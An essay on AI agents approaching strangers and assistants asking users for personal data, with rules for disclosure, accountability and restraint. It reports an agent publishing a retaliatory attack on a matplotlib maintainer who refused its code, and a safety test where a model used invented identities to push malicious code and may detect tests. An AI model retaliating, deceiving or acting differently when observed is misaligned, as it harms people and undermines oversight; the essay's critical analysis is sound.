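The same uncertainty could hide a crime, since someone who photographs a building for $50 may not know what the picture is for. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* points out that criminals used to have to find accomplices through slow, risky channels, and that a marketplace open to software removes much of that difficulty. Workers would be safer if the site told them who was paying and why, and if they could turn down jobs with no stated purpose.

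### Why reviewing code is work

Open-source software is free for anyone to use and change. People outside a project suggest changes through pull requests, and a maintainer decides whether to accept each one. The maintainer has to understand the change, check that it doesn't break anything else, and judge whether it will still be worth keeping in five years. Matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month, so a careless approval could affect many people.

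Until recently, the effort of writing code limited how many changes people submitted to a project. Someone who had spent an evening on a change was likely to care about it and answer questions. An agent can write a change in minutes and submit others to a dozen projects the same day, while each still takes a maintainer perhaps half an hour to review. webpack's *AI Usage Policy* therefore tells contributors to be confident that a review is "a good use of scarce maintainer time".

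Maintainers also review beginners' code that they could have written faster themselves, because beginners learn and some of them stay. The silx project's *Policy on generative AI* bans AI from easy tasks because their value lies in what a human learns by doing them, which "is wasted on an AI".

### The matplotlib case

In early 2026, Scott Shambaugh found a way to make part of matplotlib slightly faster. He left the change for a newcomer, although he says measuring the gain and writing up the task took him longer than making the change would have.

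An agent called MJ Rathbun took the task instead. *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's own blog dated 10 February, describes a first attempt that replaced all 52 uses of a slow function across 20 files. The project's automatic tests failed almost immediately. The agent then narrowed the change to three places and reported that the operation's running time fell by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 millionths of a second.

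Shambaugh closed the request. Matplotlib's policy required a person to be involved in any new code and to show that they understood it, and it reserved beginners' tasks for people. According to the agent, he did not review the code and said the task was "intended for human contributors".

The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. It had searched his past contributions and called him a hypocrite because the project had accepted a 25% speed-up of his own. It claimed he felt threatened by AI and was protecting a "little fiefdom". The agent then linked to the post in a comment on the closed request, writing "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Shambaugh says the post presented invented details as fact and the agent had looked up personal information about him.

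A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), puts the attack under the heading "Counterattack" and lists "Fight back" among the lessons learned. The next steps it gives include watching whether Shambaugh "doubles down" and perhaps appealing to the other maintainers.

The agent soon apologised. In the text preserved on Longterm Wiki, it called its response "personal and unfair" and wrote that it should have asked for clarification instead of escalating. But it left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects. Matplotlib's maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth adding.

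The post did some damage. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. Ars Technica also published an article about the affair that quoted Shambaugh saying things an AI tool had made up, and later withdrew the article.

The anonymous operator called the project a "social experiment". In the messages that Shambaugh published, the operator denies ordering the attack or reading it in advance. When the agent reported comments on its requests, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" but kept it running for six more days. The file that set the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down and not to be an asshole. The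 latter instruction was evidently not enough to prevent the attack.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. His best evidence is the activity record, which he says shows the agent working day and night for 59 hours and publishing the attack eight hours in. This makes a human impostor unlikely, but the operator could still have sent the agent an instruction during that time. Whether or not that happened, the operator had given the agent the power to publish without anyone checking what it wrote.

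### Threat, retaliation or criticism

To threaten someone is to tell them, before they refuse, that refusing will leave them below their baseline. To retaliate is to harm someone for what they have already done. To criticize is to give reasons for thinking an act or decision was wrong.

The attack was not a threat. The agent gave no warning before Shambaugh closed the request, so fear of the post can't have been a reason for him to accept the code. He could still have reopened the request afterwards, and the agent's plan to watch whether he "doubles down" suggests more might follow. But the only consequence the agent named was an appeal to the other maintainers, which any contributor may make. Anthropic describes the post as an attempt "to coerce him into reversing the decision". The agent may well have been trying to do that, but without a threat the post wasn't coercion, and Shambaugh kept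 the request closed.

The post's claim that projects should judge code by its quality, whoever wrote it, is a serious argument, and maintainers of widely used software should expect people to dispute their decisions in public. But the remarks about Shambaugh's ego have no bearing on whether he was right, since an insecure maintainer can still apply a sensible policy.

Taken as a whole, the post was retaliation, whether or not the agent felt anything. The agent went through Shambaugh's history only after he refused it, used what it found to damage his reputation, and called the result a counterattack. Retaliation also pressures other people, because a maintainer who has read about the case may approve a doubtful change to avoid the same treatment.

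404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that another agent wrote several angry blog posts after volunteer editors banned it. In one, it defended its edits by saying that they cited verifiable sources. That is criticism, because the editors can check whether it is true and whether it matters, and the same test might separate legitimate criticism from illegitimate pressure in other cases.

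### Invented identities in a safety test

During a test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer for approval, which the maintainer refused. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and investigators found no resulting harm. In 10 of the 122 test runs, an agent took unauthorised action aimed at real people or organisations.

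Maintainers reasonably treat several people asking for the same change as a sign that users want it. An agent that invents five identities to request a change can therefore fake the evidence a careful maintainer would rely on, as well as hide who is asking.

The institute and Anthropic each published an analysis in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations for AISI. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI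 Test* (2026).

Newer models behaved better in these tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether training has improved the models or the models have become better at detecting tests. The second explanation would be much less reassuring for maintainers, who deal with agents outside tests.

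Like Shambaugh, the maintainer in this case had not agreed to take part. But AISI identified itself, worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to notify the people the model had contacted, and changed its procedures. Shambaugh got an anonymous explanation and, in his words, a "half-hearted apology".

### Four rules for agents that approach strangers

Disclosure is the easiest rule to justify. Matplotlib now asks contributors, on its form for new requests, whether and how they used AI. Shambaugh already knew that MJ Rathbun was an agent, so disclosure would not have prevented the attack on him. But knowing this helped him, because he could tell that the angry post did not come from an obsessive person who might want to hurt him physically. The rule is weaker if projects reject every agent that identifies itself, because operators then have a reason to hide what their agents are.

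An agent that is openly an AI still needs a person responsible for it. webpack treats the human contributor as the author and holds that person fully accountable for AI-written code. Shambaugh wants operators to be liable for what their agents do, and platforms to make sure agents can be traced to their owners. An operator can require approval before an agent puts anything online, or switch the agent off, so MJ Rathbun was wrong to object in a later comment that an operator can do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions.

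The better objection is about privacy. Many people contribute to open source under a pseudonym, some because their employer or government would disapprove. A platform could meet this concern by verifying who runs an agent and releasing the name only after a serious complaint. Some operators will avoid verification by running their agents through ordinary accounts, so the rule would work better against careless operators than malicious ones.

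An agent can respect a refusal and still question it once. It could ask which policy applied, or whether the project would accept the change from a human. If the answer is still no, it should stop, and so should any other agent with the same operator. Adi's ten messages to Rogers would have broken this rule, although Rogers had only hesitated. A limit on messages to people who haven't answered would therefore be useful too.

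Limits on volume protect maintainers even from polite agents. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* asks newcomers to see their first pull request through before opening another. That is enough for people, but 500 agents could each follow the rule and still open 500 pull requests. A project therefore also needs a limit on the total, such as ten AI-written pull requests a week, and a way to count all of an operator's agents as one contributor.

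### Whether the rules block useful work

Several projects have imposed bans rather than limits. NumPy's *AI Policy* forbids agents from submitting pull requests on their own, and The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* bans all contributions by agents. The objection to such rules is that they deprive users of improvements. If an agent makes a library faster or fixes a fault, millions of people could benefit, whoever wrote the code. This objection has grown stronger since February because agents are now much better programmers, and a policy written in response to bad submissions may soon exclude mostly good ones.

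Maintainers can't tell which submissions are good until they have reviewed them. Suppose a review takes half an hour, and a good change saves the maintainers two hours of work. If one submission in ten is good, they spend five hours reviewing to save two. They break even only when one in four is good. If the operator checks the code first and sends only the good change, the maintainers spend half an hour to save two hours.

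NumPy and webpack ask for roughly this. Both accept AI-written code as long as a person has read it and takes responsibility for it. They mainly lose contributions that nobody was willing to check, and a project that wants those can still invite them.

Maintainers can also run their own agents, on tasks they choose and with instructions they trust. NumPy makes a similar point about chatting with agents: "If the developers want to chat with a chatbot, they can do so themselves." An operator with spare computing budget could offer it to the maintainers and let them decide how to use it. That would help more than unrequested code at a project with too few people to read the changes already proposed.

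A strict ban is hardest to justify for security flaws, because a project that ignores an agent's warning may leave its users exposed. A separate, private channel would let agents report these flaws without asking anyone to approve their code. The channel would need its own limit on volume, since many false alarms would take up the same maintainers' time.

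## How an assistant should ask

Someone talking to an assistant, unlike a maintainer who hears from an unknown agent, will usually assume its questions are part of the help. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 825,000 exchanges that 300 people had with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2026. Over that time, people disclosed more personal data and more kinds of it. The share of conversations in which they took up at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

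People still turned down more than half of ChatGPT's suggestions: it proposed a direction in 43% of exchanges, and people followed it in 18% of all exchanges. The participants were regular users, each with at least 100 conversations, and they may have followed more suggestions simply because ChatGPT made more of them. But many people will probably answer when an assistant asks for something personal, so it matters how it asks.

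### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, though OpenAI admits that its products don't yet fully comply. The rules described here are from the 27 October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, which mainly concern teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own limits.

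OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Its "root" rules come first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's other instructions come next, then those of the operator (the business that builds a product on the model), then the user's.

When a request is unclear, OpenAI wants the assistant to make a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. The assistant should assume people want what an average, reasonable person would want, and skip trivial questions. For a longer task, it should agree on limits with the user at the start. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London. It replies with a single list of the dates, the hotel, a budget of $4,000 and its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, then asks for corrections. OpenAI warns that people who must confirm every small step may get used to approving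 everything.

OpenAI forbids the assistant from ever asking about a person's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. For example, if someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb and shows no sign of wanting to build one, the assistant should calculate it. A good reason for this rule is that people with bad intentions will lie, so the question mostly inconveniences honest users.

A root rule also forbids the assistant to pursue goals of its own, and OpenAI's examples of such goals include selling upgrades and accumulating data. So an assistant may not decide on its own to coax out someone's life story for use as training material. OpenAI or an operator can still decide to collect data, and the assistant may help them, because the rule restricts only what the assistant does on its own initiative.

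OpenAI's section on protecting people's privacy covers what the assistant reveals about others, such as a mayor's personal phone number, not what it may ask users about themselves. OpenAI comes closer in its advice on outside websites, where it tells the assistant to be wary of any site that requests information the user's task doesn't need. In its example, a web page offers to check whether someone qualifies for a tax credit if the assistant puts their social security number in the web address. Whether the task needs the information would also be a good test for the assistant's own questions.

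OpenAI gives operators a lot of freedom, partly because it expects operators who restrict users too much to lose them to competitors. That argument is weaker for data collection, since users notice a restriction but may never find out what happened to a phone number they shared. OpenAI says the assistant must not quietly follow an operator's instructions in a way that misleads the user, but it makes an exception for instructions the operator has marked as confidential.

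OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people on a large scale or target them individually. Its rule on politics bars the assistant from writing a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to change his vote. A request for personal details that exploits a user's loneliness works in much the same way and seems no more acceptable.

### How hard to press

People who agree that an assistant must not lie or threaten can still disagree about what it should do when someone declines to answer.

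On the strictest view, the assistant should ask only for what the task needs and accept any answer, including none. People often have reasons for refusing that the assistant can't see. A woman who won't say where she lives may have a violent husband who reads her messages, and explaining her refusal could put her in danger. Scale is another argument for restraint, because an assistant's wording can influence far more people than a friend who talks one person into answering. If a persuasive sentence gets an extra 2% of 100 million users to answer, two million people have told a company something they would otherwise have kept private.

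This view wrongly treats every refusal as informed. Someone may refuse to give their age because they think it is for advertising, when the assistant needs it to give safe medical advice. Defenders of honest persuasion think the assistant should correct the mistake. They would let it give true and relevant reasons even after a refusal, because a person who knows why an answer matters can make a better decision.

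An assistant can keep producing true reasons faster than a person can weigh them, and it chooses which ones to mention. If it tells a customer that giving her phone number will speed up a refund, but not that the shop will text her offers, it misinforms her without saying anything false. Honest persuasion therefore has to be brief and include the main reason for saying no.

Others would let the assistant press harder when the user's own safety depends on the answer. Emergency call handlers will ask for an address repeatedly, and few people think them rude. Fear, drink or an overdose can impair someone's judgement, so a refusal may not reflect what they would want an hour later. An unwanted question is also far less harmful than a missing address, which can be fatal.

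Pressing people for information can backfire, though. Suppose an assistant is talking to people in danger, and the outcome is worth 100 if they give their location, 60 if they keep talking without giving it, and 0 if they leave the conversation.

| | Give a location | Keep talking without giving it | Leave | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant asks once | 30% | 60% | 10% | 66 |
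| The assistant keeps asking | 40% | 35% | 25% | 61 |

Pressing gets more locations but leaves people worse off on average. These figures are invented, and real ones might favour pressing, but the example shows that a service can't judge its approach by how many people answer.

OpenAI wants its models to try to prevent imminent harm without overstepping. A model watching live video should speak up if the user is standing under unstable scaffolding, but if the user walks away from a pan on a lit stove, it should say nothing until there is dark smoke. If a user is frightened of someone lingering outside the house, the model should tell them to call the emergency services. OpenAI treats it as a violation if the model says it is contacting the police itself.

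The three views differ on what an assistant may do after a person refuses. Under the strict view, it must stop asking. Honest persuasion allows it to offer another true reason, and the safety view allows it to repeat the question if the danger is serious enough. The safety view also requires somebody to decide what counts as danger, and a company could describe almost any question as a safety question. One way to limit this is to let danger justify only asking again and speaking more bluntly. It should not justify lying. A false "I've already called an ambulance" might save someone, but once people learn that assistants tell such lies, those in danger have a reason to keep quiet.

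### Rules for asking

Supporters of all three views could accept the rules below, as long as the one about asking once leaves room for emergencies.

The assistant should say what it needs and why, so that the person can judge the reason and perhaps offer something better. Someone who learns that an assistant wants a bank statement to check their income might send a payslip instead, which doesn't show what they bought that month. Explanations make questions longer, so the assistant should include one only when the purpose isn't clear from the question. A travel assistant booking a trip to Portland can ask "Oregon or Maine?" without explaining why. Having to give a reason also helps to screen out bad questions, because if the real reason would be embarrassing to give, the assistant probably shouldn't ask.

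Asking for as little as possible protects people against misuse that nobody has thought of yet, since a company can't leak an answer it never received. People don't reliably protect themselves. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) had ten computer science students use a copy of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising documents and drafting emails, with material that contained personal details. In the first session, the students concentrated on the work and showed little concern for privacy. In the second, whenever they tried to send something like a name or an address, a panel gave them the option to remove it, make it vaguer or replace it with a fake. They became more careful, and sometimes protected details by hand as well.

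The panel always came second and the researchers supplied the personal details, so we can't tell from the study how much such a warning would change ordinary use. Still, it suggests that an assistant that needs an error message should ask for that, not the whole file. Narrow questions can miss things, and a doctor who asks only about a cough may never hear about the weight loss. An optional "Is there anything else I should know?" would catch most of what they miss.

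It also matters who will receive the answer. An employee may be willing to mention a bad back to get advice about chairs, but not if a manager can read the chat. A complete list of recipients would be too long for most users to read, so the assistant should name the one the user would least expect. Often the assistant doesn't know where an answer will go. If the operator hasn't told it who can see the chats, it should say so and not promise confidentiality.

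People should be able to continue without answering the assistant's question. Otherwise, those who want to protect their privacy have to choose between giving up and lying, and a false answer may be worse for them than none. If they don't answer, the assistant can cover each possibility, give a general answer or state an assumption. Sometimes a general answer would be dangerous, as when the dose of a medicine depends on a child's weight. The assistant should then say so and send the person to a pharmacist.

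Asking only once respects the person's answer. If they ignored the question, a single reminder is fair. After a clear "no", the assistant should ask again only if something has changed, such as a new task that can't go ahead without the answer or a new sign of danger. This rule is hard to follow across conversations, because an assistant that forgets each one will ask again tomorrow, while one that remembers has to keep a record that the person wouldn't give their address, which can itself be revealing. Storing the refusal as a setting that the user can see and delete is a tolerable compromise.

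An assistant should never withhold help that someone already has a right to in order to get data from them. An access condition that is fair at the start of a task becomes leverage if the assistant introduces it halfway through. A company can fairly argue that people who pay nothing have no right to help with the next task, but they still have a right to work the assistant has already finished for them and to an emergency number, which the assistant can easily give and a frightened person may struggle to find.

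### Four cases

Someone asks whether aspirin is all right for a fever. Children and teenagers with a viral infection generally shouldn't take it, because doctors have linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can damage the brain and liver.

- Poor: "Please enter your date of birth to continue."
- Good: "Is this for someone under 20? Aspirin can cause a rare but serious illness in children and teenagers with a fever. If you'd rather not say, a pharmacist can suggest something suitable. Adults should check the label too."

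A date of birth reveals more than the advice requires. The good version gives most of the answer up front, so a user who doesn't reply still knows what to avoid. If the user wanted a dose for a child, the assistant would need to know more.

An honest assistant might also have to say what else the answer could affect. OpenAI estimates the ages of ChatGPT users partly from what they talk about, so ChatGPT couldn't promise that a user's age would affect only the medical advice. A 15-year-old who expects to lose features by telling the truth may claim to be 25, and then get the wrong advice about aspirin. OpenAI could leave ages given in medical questions out of its estimates, which would make it safer for users to tell the truth, but it would then be ignoring good evidence about the teenagers it is trying to protect.

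The second user writes that her partner has threatened to kill her, and she won't say where she is.

- Poor: "I can't help you unless you share your location."
- Good: "If it's safe to call, ring the emergency number now. It's 911 in the US and Canada, 112 in the EU and 999 in the UK. If you tell me your country, I can look for a helpline, but you don't have to. Is there somewhere safe you can go?"

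The good version gives help first and asks only for her country. Her street address has no value under the value-of-information rule because the assistant can't send anyone there. OpenAI's sample reply to someone asking about suicide is similar. It gives the American crisis number and tells people elsewhere to contact local health services, without first asking where they are.

The assistant has more reason to press for the address if trained staff monitor the service and can send help. It could then ask more than once, provided it tells her exactly who will receive the address. But she may know something the staff don't, for example that her partner reads her messages or that a visit from the police would provoke him.

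Next, an online shop tells its assistant to collect phone numbers for marketing, and a customer asks where her parcel is.

- Poor: "I need your phone number to verify your order."
- Good: "Your parcel should arrive on Thursday. The shop would also like your phone number so that it can text you offers. That's optional and won't affect your order."

Operators' instructions outrank users', so a model that follows OpenAI's rules would normally ask for the number. OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee. A cashier does nothing wrong by asking for a phone number, but inventing a security check to get it would be cheating the customer. If hardly anyone agrees when the assistant asks plainly, most of the numbers it would have collected with the invented check would have come from people who misunderstood the request.

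The shop could also mark its marketing plans as confidential. OpenAI's exception might then let the assistant ask for the number without mentioning the offers. The assistant would do better not to ask, or to say it can't explain what the number is for, because a customer can't sensibly agree to a purpose the shop is hiding from her.

Finally, a retired engineer notices a mistake in an assistant's account of how railway signals fail. Explaining it properly would take her 20 minutes and might help many other users.

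- Poor: "Thousands of people could be misled if you don't write this up. Can I count on you?"
- Good: "Thank you. Here is a corrected answer. Other people won't benefit unless the company uses your correction, and I don't know whether it will. If you'd like to report the mistake, there's a feedback button. It's unpaid."

There is a decent argument for asking her to do more. The burden is small, the benefit could be large, and people correct online encyclopedias without pay. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it hopes more people can "access, understand, and help shape" AI. But under the company's 2025 rules, its assistant should never act directly to benefit humanity unless someone has instructed it to.

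That is a sensible division of labour, because the company can find out whether the correction is useful and pay for it. Even at the $400 an hour advertised to some lawyers, 20 minutes would cost only $133. The engineer may be glad to help for free, but if the assistant has made her feel guilty, nobody can tell whether she is helping gladly.

### Interviews, where drawing people out is the purpose

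A chatbot that conducts interviews seems bound to break the rule to ask for as little as possible, since its job is to get people to say more. Anthropic has built one for large-scale use, called Anthropic Interviewer. *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) mentions it as an example of a growing trend and warns that the rich detail in such interviews makes people easy to identify, now that AI agents can search the web for matches.

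Their own experiment tested whether people would protect themselves if they could edit their answers afterwards. The researchers recruited 188 Americans who had used AI in job interviews or to prepare for them. A chatbot asked about their education, their current job and how they got it, then about their use of AI, including whether they had hidden it. Its instructions were to "elicit a concrete personal story". A second model checked whether each answer covered the required points, and the chatbot asked a follow-up question if it didn't. People could skip any question.

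After the interview, one group submitted the transcript unedited, and another could edit it freely. For the third group, a model underlined identifying details and offered to replace each one with a label, such as "[NAME1]", or with a vaguer description, such as "local school district" for a named district.

| After the interview | People | Identifying details per message at the end | People who reduced their identifying details |
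|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 66 | 0.247 | Not applicable |
| Free editing | 62 | 0.259 | 22.6% |
| Editing with AI suggestions | 60 | 0.107 | 71.2% |

With the suggestions, people removed 41.2% of the identifying details. Those who edited freely ended up with 2.6% more identifying details than they started with, because most of their edits had nothing to do with privacy and some added new details. Li and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of the answers. A language model did the scoring, and its agreement with human scorers was substantial but not perfect.

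The suggestions helped proportionally least for the people who had revealed the most details. The quarter of people who had revealed the fewest started with about 3.5 each and removed 62% of them on average. The quarter who had revealed the most started with about 13 and removed 36%, which still left them with more than the first group had started with.

The researchers paid a flat $4 for an interview that took a median of 19 minutes, or about $12.60 an hour. A flat fee is better than paying for each story, because nobody earns more by revealing more. But the researchers paid only those who completed every task, which discourages people from stopping early.

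The researchers asked everyone in the two editing groups whether they would also share the original transcript, and made clear that they could refuse. All 122 agreed, including people who had just removed the name of their school or employer. Because everyone agreed, we can't tell why. They may have trusted the researchers and edited with a wider audience in mind, or they may have clicked "yes" out of habit.

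Editing at the end also comes late, because the system sent people's answers to OpenAI's models and periodically saved copies on a server during the interview. Removing an employer's name from the final transcript doesn't remove it from those copies. Nezhad and colleagues' panel checked each message in the user's browser before sending it, which protects people better but interrupts them. Li and colleagues avoided warnings during the interview because they wanted to see what people would naturally disclose, but that reason doesn't apply to a company that only wants to know what its users think.

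Fair pay, clear consent and a guided edit are probably enough when the subject is harmless. For a secret that could get someone fired, the interviewer should also delete the originals, restrict who can read the transcripts and pay people who stop early.

The rule about asking for the least can still work in an interview if it limits identifying details rather than the length of the story. A chatbot can ask what went wrong in a job interview and say there is no need to name the company. If it asks about someone's education, current job and route into it before asking about hidden use of AI, a confession becomes easier to connect to that person, even after they have removed every name. The story may also involve a manager or colleague who never agreed to the interview, so the software should flag their details too.
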